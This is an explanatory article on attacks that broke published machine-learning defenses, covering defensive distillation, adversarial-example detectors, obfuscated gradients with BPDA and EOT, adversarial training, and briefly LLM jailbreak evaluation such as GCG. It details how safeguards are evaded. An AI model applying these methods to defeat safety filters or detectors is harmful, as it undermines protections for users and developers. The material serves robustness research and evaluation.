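# Attacks That Defeat Published Machine-Learning Safety Techniques

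## What does it mean to break a published safety technique?

Machine-learning safety techniques are methods for keeping a trained model from giving wrong or harmful outputs, especially when someone is trying to provoke them. Some train an image classifier to be harder to fool, while others put filters around a chatbot or change what a language model can recall. Researchers publish a technique with measurements of how well it held up, and other researchers then attack it. A break is an attack that shows a published technique does not deliver the protection its authors claimed.

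Breaks are common. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defenses for classifiers soon turned out to be wrong. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 recent defenses for language models, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks.

### Gradients, for training and for attack

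A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A classifier of handwritten digits, for example, receives an image as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. These intermediate vectors are called activations. The network then produces ten scores, called logits, one per digit, and a final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to one.

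Developers train the network by running labelled images through it and computing a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct digit a low probability. They then use calculus to find the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed a little. In gradient descent, the training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Language models are trained the same way. Their input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), their output is a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is large when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model refuse harmful requests, among other things, and anyone who has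 the weights can do it too.

The same calculus works on the input. An attacker leaves the weights alone, asks how the loss changes with each pixel, and steps uphill. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the usual update as

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{normalize}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

where $x_0$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. Proj pulls the image back whenever it strays too far from the original. After perhaps a thousand steps the picture can look the same to a person and still land in the wrong class. Such an input is an adversarial example. An untargeted attack settles for any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to reach one that the attacker picked beforehand. "Too far" needs a measure, and the common ones are the number of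 pixels changed ($L_0$), ordinary Euclidean distance ($L_2$) and the largest change to any single pixel ($L_\infty$).

Text is harder to optimize than images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. Attackers compute gradients on the continuous vectors that represent tokens and then convert the results back to real tokens, which often loses the benefit. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a widely used method of this kind, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimize a 20-token suffix. Success is also harder to define. An attack on an image succeeds if a small change produces a wrong label, but "harmful text" has no formal definition, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. Attackers therefore optimize stand-ins, such as the probability that the answer opens with an agreement to help. Rando, Zhang and colleagues add that people working by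 hand were still finding stronger attacks on language models than the optimizers were.

### What the attacker may know and do

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can touch. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defense itself, on the ground that a claim without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false: an attacker free to repaint the whole image, or to flip bits in the weights, defeats any classifier. "No change of Euclidean length up to 1.5 alters the label" is a claim that an experiment can contradict. If an attacker succeeds with a change of length 1.4, that is a break. Success with a change that is small only by some other measure may be well worth publishing, but the defenders never promised to stop it. (Whether a given attack kept to the rules is a frequent subject of dispute.)

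With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute activations and gradients. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs. For language models, it matters whether those outputs include scores for candidate tokens or only the finished text, and services differ in which they reveal. In either case, the convention is to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. Defenders may keep a secret if they can replace it easily and nobody can extract it through queries, as with an encryption key. Withholding the weights offers limited protection because adversarial examples often transfer between models. An attacker can train a substitute model, find adversarial examples that fool it, and use them against the original.

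Attackers are now allowed more access to language models, including the ability to fine-tune them. Rando and colleagues note that fine-tuning an image classifier until it misreads everything would be pointless. But an attacker who fine-tunes a language model until it answers dangerous questions gets what he wanted, and some researchers now claim their defenses can withstand fine-tuning.

Static evaluation tests a defense on a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to that defense, such as a list of old jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse). Attackers design an adaptive attack after the defense is fixed, using their knowledge of how it works. Running an existing algorithm at its default settings is not adaptive, even if it was the best attack on earlier defenses.

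### The attack success rate

Most results come as an attack success rate: the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which an attack achieves its goal. Those two denominators can give wildly different numbers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reexamined a published contest on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The winner had kept the highest-scoring of 392 sampled responses to each request; the loser had one response. If a single sample succeeds with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

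$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

They then applied no attack and sampled 50 responses to each of 160 requests from a smaller Llama 2 model, using a setting that makes responses more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests.

A person or, more often, another model also has to judge whether a response counts as a success. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it counts as successes. The expected measured rate is $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true success rate of 50%, but a judge that is 80% accurate on both gives measured rates of 60% and 46%. The judge counts more failures as successes than the reverse for the first model, and misses more successes than it wrongly adds for the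 second.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

A claim of robustness is a claim about every permitted input. One working attack refutes it, whereas a failed attack shows that this particular search, with these settings, found nothing. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the point into a formula. The quantity one wants is the true adversarial risk

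$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\Big],$$

the average, over images $x$ with labels $y$, of the worst loss $\ell$ that the model $m_\theta$ suffers anywhere within distance $\epsilon$ of the image. Finding that worst point exactly is usually out of reach. Evaluators therefore use the loss at whatever point an actual attack $f$ turns up:

$$\hat{L}(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(m_\theta(f(\theta,x,y)), y)\big].$$

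An attack cannot find a point worse than the worst one, so the measured adversarial risk $\hat{L}$ can be lower than the true risk $L$ but never higher. Ordinary test error can be off in either direction and is right on average. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between $L$ and $\hat{L}$ the model's obscurity to that attack. A good score may mean that few adversarial examples exist, or that many exist and the attack $f$ missed them, and the score alone doesn't show which.

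Random testing can miss rare failures that an attacker could find, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a system that fails once in a billion random trials has a better than 99.9% chance of passing a test of a million trials.

Most published claims are rates, such as "under attack, accuracy stays at 75%", so a break has to push the rate well past the reported figure. A single image that fools the model is not enough. Failed attacks are some evidence that a defense works if capable people who understood it tried hard to defeat it. Without a mathematical proof, they are the only evidence available. Proofs exist for some networks, but in 2019 they typically covered a specific set of images and far smaller changes than the best unproven defenses seemed to withstand.

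### The case of defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks: engineers train a small network on the output probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept both networks the same size and used the procedure for protection. It relies on a softmax with a temperature $T$,

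$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}},$$

where the $z_i$ are the logits. A high temperature flattens the probabilities. The defender trains a first network at high $T$ and records its probabilities for every training image, so that a badly written 7 might get the label "0.6 seven, 0.4 one". A second, identical network then trains on these soft labels at the same $T$. For actual use the temperature goes back to 1.

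The reasoning was that attackers rely on gradients. When the output changes steeply with the pixels, a small alteration is enough to change the class, so flattening the output would force the attacker to alter more. Papernot and colleagues showed that for fixed logits the derivative of the softmax output shrinks as $T$ grows. They supposed that the lower sensitivity would stay in the weights once $T$ returned to 1, but said that this step needed more formal analysis.

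Defensive distillation looked excellent in these tests. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the attack tried to push each of 100 images into all nine wrong classes by changing at most 112 pixels. It reached 95.89% of these 900 targets on an ordinary network and 0.45% on one distilled at $T = 100$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, success fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on normal images hardly changed. Gradients shrank by factors of up to $10^{30}$. For 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average gradient fell below $10^{-40}$, close to the smallest number the experiments' 32-bit arithmetic can represent, which in hindsight was a warning sign. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported a further test with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in one step. Its success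 dropped from 88.03% to under 1.5%. All of these tests were static evaluations, because neither attack was designed with distillation in mind.

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains why the attack was failing. The derivation holds the logits fixed, but training changes them. When the softmax divides every logit by 100, training can still lower the loss by making the logits about 100 times larger. This happened in practice, with the average sum of the logits' absolute values rising from 5.8 in the ordinary network to 482 in the distilled one. After training, the division is removed and the enlarged logits go straight into the softmax. If the two leading logits differ by 5, the runner-up has a probability of about 0.7%, and a small change to a pixel shifts it measurably. If they differ by 500, the probability is around $10^{-217}$,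 which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, so the gradient is also zero. The attack then has no gradient to follow, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

The repair was to divide the logits by $T$ again before computing gradients:

$$\hat{F}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x)/T),$$

with $Z(x)$ the vector of logits. Dividing all the logits by one positive number leaves their order unchanged, so an image that fools the rescaled network fools the real one too. With this and two smaller changes to how the algorithm selects pixels, the attack reached its chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image. On an undefended network the same attack succeeded 86% of the time. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison is not quite fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

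Weeks later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) published a fuller study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They built three new attacks, one for each distance measure, and all three succeeded on 100% of images on distilled networks for both datasets. Distillation made attacks slightly harder, raising the average Euclidean change from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, where turning a single gray pixel from black to white would count as 1. Raising the temperature did not help further, since its correlation with the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find on MNIST was −0.05. They also built adversarial examples that an undefended network misclassified with high confidence, and these transferred to the distilled network at rates of up to 100%. Rescaling the logits did not make the fast gradient sign method work again, and they could not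 explain why.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later classified vanishing gradients of this kind as one form of a broader problem, which it called obfuscated gradients.

### Evaluation, implementation and idea

A break can refute a technique's evaluation, its implementation or the idea behind it, and each requires different evidence. For defensive distillation, the evaluation was entirely refuted. The reported attack success rate of 0.45% reflected a weakness in one attack, which its inventors had never claimed was optimal. But a defense can be sound even if its evaluation is worthless, so tracing the attack's failure to the logits would not by itself have shown that distilled networks were insecure.

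The new attacks broke the implementation because they worked on networks trained by the published method. The transfer result matters most because it shows that the problem went beyond vanishing gradients, which a defender might have hoped to fix with more precise arithmetic or smaller logits. Images made on an undefended network fooled the distilled one without any use of its gradients, so the weakness was in the location of its boundaries between classes.

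Breaking defensive distillation counted against only part of the idea behind it. The specific hypothesis was that training on soft labels at high temperature makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input, but temperature made no difference to how far an attacker had to move an image to get it misclassified. The results don't count against the broader idea that a classifier is harder to fool if its decisions stay stable around each image, because the distilled networks never had that stability. Their probabilities were flat to machine precision, but the nearest wrong class was about as close as it was without distillation.

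Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, conceded that attackers could evade the original method and that it had masked its gradients. Their new version kept the temperature at 1 throughout, labelled training images with the first network's uncertainty, estimated from repeated runs with randomly disabled neurons, and added an extra class for suspicious inputs. On MNIST, attacks did about equally well with the defended network's gradients and with a substitute's, which is some evidence that the gradients were no longer masked. Accuracy fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, one attack still worked over a range of settings, and they called the evaluation preliminary. Tramèr and colleagues, after defeating thirteen later defenses, likewise declined to say that the underlying techniques had no merit. They allowed that another version might help, but said that anyone who claims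 this has to show it against a strong adaptive attack.

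## Why did most of the image defenses of 2018 fail?

Most of the image defenses of 2018 failed because they removed the gradients that attackers used to find adversarial examples, but not the examples themselves. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed this in 2018 for seven of nine defenses from a single conference. A year earlier, Carlini and Wagner had found a related problem in methods that try to detect adversarial examples.

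By 2017 several research groups had switched from trying to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. They hoped that adversarial images differ measurably from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors from seven papers and evaded them all.

### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner first tested ten detectors against an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists and runs a strong attack on the classifier alone. Six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had reported. One of them, which monitored a network's inner layers, caught 99% of the images that older attacks produced on CIFAR-10. It caught 81% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's own attack, and had to reject 28% of ordinary photographs to do so.

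An attacker with the weights of both the classifier and the detector did even better. Five detectors added no robustness against this attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner also tested an attacker who knows how the defenders trained the detector but has to train a copy on other data.

One proposal added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and trained it on attacked images with that label. The classifier flagged 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of the defense. But an attacker who knows about the extra class can treat it as one more output to avoid. Carlini and Wagner's usual attack succeeded every time against the defended network, and the average Euclidean change to an image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. They also attacked a copy trained on a different half of the data, and 98% of the resulting images fooled the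 original.

Some detectors are separate networks, which means that the attacker has two things to fool at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function. If the classifier has $N$ classes and logits $Z_F$, and the detector's output $Z_D$ is positive when it flags an image, let

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

When the detector flags the image, the factor $Z_D(x)+1$ exceeds 1 and class $N+1$ has the highest score. Otherwise, the classifier's top class does. So an image that $G$ puts in the attacker's chosen class fools the classifier and passes the detector, and any standard attack can search for one.

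The supposed differences between natural and adversarial images often turned out to be artifacts of the dataset used for testing. Principal component analysis rewrites an image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much each varies across the dataset, and one detector flagged adversarial digits by their unusual use of the last patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the images' margins. MNIST centers small digits on a larger grid, so pixels near the border are almost always exactly black, and the attacks changed them slightly. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame, they found no detectable difference. Another detector measured how closely an image's activations resembled those of training images in the same class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical than the photographs they came from. The detector offered some protection on MNIST, because evading it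 raised the average change to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice.

The most instructive case was a detector that runs the network many times with randomly disabled neurons and flags images on which the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the attacks Carlini and Wagner made with their merged function. Their loss used the network's probabilities, which range over many orders of magnitude, and gradient descent works poorly on such values. They had to replace the merged function with a different loss. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector worked fairly well.

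### Shattered gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied this kind of failure in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined the nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, that were said to withstand white-box attackers but had no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine depended on obfuscated gradients, which came in three forms.

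A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Suppose a defense rounds each pixel's brightness $x$ to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it, and the classifier's loss for one pixel is $u^2$, where $u$ is the rounded value. At $x = 0.52$, the rounded value is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. Moving $x$ to 0.521 changes neither. The chain rule also gives a gradient of 0, because the loss has slope $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ with respect to $u$ and the rounding step has slope 0. An attacker who relies on that gradient would therefore leave the pixel unchanged.

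The attacker can instead treat the rounding step as having slope 1, but only when computing the gradient. The estimate becomes $1 \times 1 = 1$, so the attacker increases $x$. A step of 0.02 brings $x$ to 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5, and the loss stays at 0.25. The next step brings $x$ to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, and the loss jumps to 0.36. The estimated slope was wrong at every point, but its sign correctly indicated which direction would increase the loss.

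Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Many defenses have the form $f(g(x))$, where $f$ is an ordinary classifier and $g$ cleans up the image while changing it little, so that $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker runs the real $g$ forward and treats it as the identity on the way back:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

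If a layer $f^i$ with no useful gradient sits deeper in the network and doesn't resemble the identity, the attacker looks for a smooth function that approximates $f^i$ and uses that for the backward pass. The resulting gradients are slightly inaccurate, so the attack usually needs more steps.

The attacker has to keep the real layer in the forward pass. In the rounding example, an attacker who dropped the rounding would compute a loss of about 0.29 at $x = 0.54$ and count it as progress, even though the defended network's loss had not changed. When Athalye and colleagues tried using the smooth function in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective on one defense and useless on another.

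### Stochastic gradients

Other defenses use randomness when they classify an image. One enlarges a 299-by-299-pixel photograph by a small random amount and places it at a random position on a 331-by-331-pixel black background. An attacker who computes the gradient for one size and position gets an image tuned to that combination, but the defense picks a new size and position when it classifies that image.

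The remedy is to attack the average. If $t$ is a transformation drawn from a distribution $T$, the attacker optimizes the expected output, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla f(t_i(x))$$

In Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker draws $k$ fresh transformations at each step, computes a gradient through each, and moves the image in the direction of the average gradient.

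Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing, dismissed an attack on many patterns at once as "computationally impossible". They tested an attack on a small fixed set of patterns, which lowered accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to that set. They used EOT, which samples from the about 12,500 combinations of size and position at each step to estimate the average over all of them. This lowered accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten random draws.

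Attacking five input transformations for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many classes, required both EOT and BPDA. The inventors of these defenses had reported accuracy above 60% under attack for the best of them and thought that the hidden randomness was particularly important. EOT defeated cropping and rescaling, and BPDA with the identity defeated JPEG compression and coarser color values. The other two defenses rebuilt the picture, one by deleting random pixels and filling them in smoothly, the other by patching it with pieces of clean photographs. Because these two are random and also impossible to differentiate, Athalye and colleagues averaged over the randomness and approximated the backward pass. Accuracy dropped to 0% at the smallest change the inventors had considered.

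### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defenses run a long loop before classifying, which leaves the function differentiable in principle but makes its gradient useless. Each pass multiplies the gradient by some factor. Over 1,000 passes, a factor of 0.9 compounds to about $10^{-46}$, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, and a factor of 1.1 compounds to about $10^{41}$.

In reparameterization, the attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop $g$ does not change, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. Substituting $x = h(z)$ into $f(g(x))$, where $f$ is the classifier, gives $f(h(z))$, which no longer contains the loop. The attacker then searches over $z$.

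Defense-GAN is a natural target. It has a generator $G$, a network trained to draw realistic digits from short codes $z$, and before classifying an image it replaces the image with the nearest digit that $G$ can draw. The idea is that a generator of realistic digits won't draw adversarial ones. Athalye and colleagues searched for codes that minimize

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier errs and $c$ sets the balance between fooling the classifier and staying near the original $x$. They found such codes for every image they tried. The generator can draw adversarial digits, and a perfect version of the defense would pass them through unchanged.

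The defense as published searches for the nearest digit by gradient descent and often misses, which alters the adversarial image slightly and makes it harmless. Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA to attack this version and succeeded 45% of the time. This is the one defense they count as partially broken. Its remaining accuracy came from search errors that its inventors had not meant as protection.

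PixelDefend works on the same principle with a different generative model, and its paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper left out a full attack because the gradients vanish and such an attack takes a lot of computation. BPDA, which needs no gradient through the loop, cut accuracy to 9%.

### Nine defenses from one conference

The table gives the accuracy that remained after the attacks. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, so an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.031 lets an attacker change each pixel by about 8 of the usual 255 brightness levels. The $L_2$ figures are normalized for image size.

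| Defense | What it does | Dataset | Permitted change | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel into a string of zeros and ones | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distances to neighbors in activation space | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 5% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0.005 ($L_2$) | 0% |
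| Stochastic activation pruning | Disables neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | MNIST | 0.005 ($L_2$) | 55% |
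| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked images | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($L_\infty$) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on images that fooled an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($L_\infty$) | 15% |

The first seven rows of the table are the defenses with obfuscated gradients. Four of them were also proposed in combination with adversarial training, but the table shows their results without it. For PixelDefend, the combination was no more robust than adversarial training alone.

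Local intrinsic dimensionality is a measure that its inventors offered as a way to study adversarial examples. They told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defense, but they had tried to evade it with an adaptive attack and failed. The measure depends on an image's nearest neighbors, which change as the attack alters the image, so following the gradient toward the current neighbors leads the attack in the wrong direction. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and attacked the ordinary classifier until it was very confident in the wrong answer. The detector passed 97% of the resulting images as normal, compared with 98% of untouched ones.

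Cascade adversarial training, in the last row, scored low, but its paper had already reported a poor result against a strong attack, so there was no claim to refute.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding in response to a theory about why adversarial examples exist. On that theory, networks behave too much like linear functions, and many tiny changes that all push the same way add up to a large one. The encoding was supposed to interrupt this. It replaces a brightness $x$ with $l$ digits, of which the $k$-th is

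$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, like mercury in a tube. A small change in brightness usually changes no digits at all.

Thermometer encoding, like rounding, leaves an attacker with no gradient. Its inventors knew this and wrote an attack that searches over the encoded digits. Under that attack, a network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by at most 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. They then used the same attack to generate images for adversarial training, and accuracy rose to 80%, far above any other defense at the time.

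For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues used

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1),$$

which gives the original digits when rounded up. For $x = 0.66$ the sixth value is 0.06, which rounds up to 1, and the seventh is 0. Unlike the real digits, these values rise steadily with $x$ once it has passed the threshold, so they have a slope to follow. With BPDA the plain version fell to 1% accuracy at half the permitted change and to 0% at the full amount.

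The adversarially trained version of the encoding defense fell from 80% to 30% accuracy. Plain adversarial training keeps 47%, so adding the encoding made the network easier to fool. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training. The network learned to resist the images that this attack could find, but it was never trained on more effective ones.

Buckman and colleagues could have caught the problem from their own results. Their network's accuracy was 80% under white-box attack, but 67% on adversarial images made using a different network with ordinary adversarial training. A white-box attacker has full access to the network and can do everything an outsider can, including using another network to make the images. The 80% figure could therefore only mean that the white-box attack had missed some adversarial examples.

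### Five warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five symptoms of obfuscated gradients. All but the fourth compare two searches for adversarial images, one of which has all the options of the other and more. If the search with more options does worse, something is wrong with it.

1. A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack has many chances to correct its course, so if it loses, it has probably become stuck at a point where every small move looks worse.
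2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. This was the sign in the thermometer results. Defensive distillation showed it too, since images made on an undefended network fooled it far more often than the first white-box attack did.
3. An attack with no limit on the change doesn't reach 100% success. Such an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, so any accuracy that survives comes from a failure of the search.
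4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients found none. Trying 100,000 random points near an image is a very inefficient search, and if it works, adversarial examples must be common enough for a functioning gradient attack to reach.
5. A larger permitted change doesn't raise the success rate. Everything within the smaller limit also lies within the larger one.

These checks take little effort and still reveal mistakes, including mistakes in attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks that read marks on ballots. One iterative attack left a network with 16% accuracy even when it could change every pixel by the full range from black to white. The researchers recognized the third sign, concluded that the standard loss was hiding the gradient, and began refining the attack.

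These signs can reveal masked gradients, but a defense that shows none of them may still be weak. Athalye and colleagues note that the signs may not cover every case. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen further defenses, most of which had already been tested against adaptive attacks.

### Why adversarial training survived

Adversarial training is an old and rather blunt idea: attack the network while training it, and train it to classify the attacked images correctly. Madry and colleagues gave it the form that Athalye and colleagues tested. Where ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss, theirs looks for

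$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} \ell(x+\delta;\, y;\, F_\theta)\Big],$$

where $F_\theta$ is the network and $\delta$ a change of at most $\epsilon$ to each of the $n$ pixel values. The inner maximum is an attack and the outer minimum is training. For every batch of images, the training program runs several steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual iterative attack. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the result.

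The quantity inside the brackets is the worst-case loss from the definition of adversarial risk, so adversarial training directly targets what the defender wants to reduce. The seven broken defenses, by themselves, only put an obstacle between the attacker and a classifier that was as fragile as before. Adversarial training adds no obstacle, since the network stays smooth and deterministic. The optimization attacks of Athalye and colleagues ran normally on the network and fooled it on about half of the images, in line with the published claim. Madry and colleagues had also run all the checks that correspond to the five signs.

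The claim that survived was modest, since a network with 47% accuracy under attack is still wrong more often than right. Athalye and colleagues added that other researchers had found the method hard to apply at ImageNet scale, and that training against one measure of distance gave only limited protection against attacks that used other measures.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness either, because the attack used during training can fail in the same ways as any other. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail on it. If each of two attacks fools a different half of the images, for example, accuracy is 50% under either one alone but 0% against an attacker who tries both.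 Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and the accuracy of a variant called bilateral adversarial training fell from 66.9% to 26.93%.

Adversarial training can mask gradients by accident when it shortens the inner attack to save compute. Using one step instead of ten takes much less compute, but the network sometimes learns to defeat that single step and suddenly loses its resistance to longer attacks, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest fast method collapsed in half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs avoided this collapse and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on a small network. Only a multi-step method that needs several times as much compute scored higher in the comparison.

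### The same benchmark in 2026

Researchers still use CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 (Madry and colleagues' 0.031) as the standard test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and corrects the figure when someone finds a stronger attack. Its rules reflect the failures of 2018 by excluding defenses that behave randomly or run an optimization loop while classifying.

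In April 2026 the network in first place on the leaderboard had 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on ordinary images. It came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97% under attack with a different type of network, but the leaderboard doesn't include that result. Both groups used adversarial training, which already worked in 2018, with larger networks and millions of synthetic images. Over eight years, this approach raised accuracy under attack from 44% to about 75%.

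One entry, *MeanSparse* (2024), seemed to go a little further. It adds a step before each activation function of an adversarially trained network to block small variations around a channel's average value. With this step, the leading network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. But inside the blocked range the output is constant, so the gradient is zero, as in the rounding example. With BPDA, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without the extra step. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the original network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives the uncorrected 75.28% as the score of the most robust CIFAR-10 network.

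The second warning sign has also reappeared. Another entry had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but adversarial images made using the network it was built from reduced that to 64.20%.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard were, on average, 7.59 percentage points less accurate than normally trained networks of the same or a closely related design. The ten most robust averaged 93.65%, while the best ordinary network reached 99.5%.

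Newer and larger systems are still vulnerable to altered images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used decade-old methods and public models to alter images in ways that misled commercial chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about what the images showed.

### What holds robust accuracy down

Scale is the obvious candidate, and Bartoldson and colleagues tested it. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones it reads

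$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the remaining letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ doesn't. Converted to accuracy, the formula levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data. Their best network took somewhat more than $10^{21}$, so the gap is a factor of nearly a billion.

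This extrapolates a long way from one family of networks and one training recipe, and a better recipe could change the result. Wu and colleagues gained about one point with a different architecture, which suggests some room for improvement but gives no sign of a shortcut.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the benchmark itself. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that had fooled their best network and estimated that people, too, would score only about 90% on the attacked test set. In roughly a tenth of cases, the permitted change had altered the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The study was small, but if the estimate is right, a network could get a perfect score only by giving answers that people would call wrong. The best networks would still score about 15 points below people.

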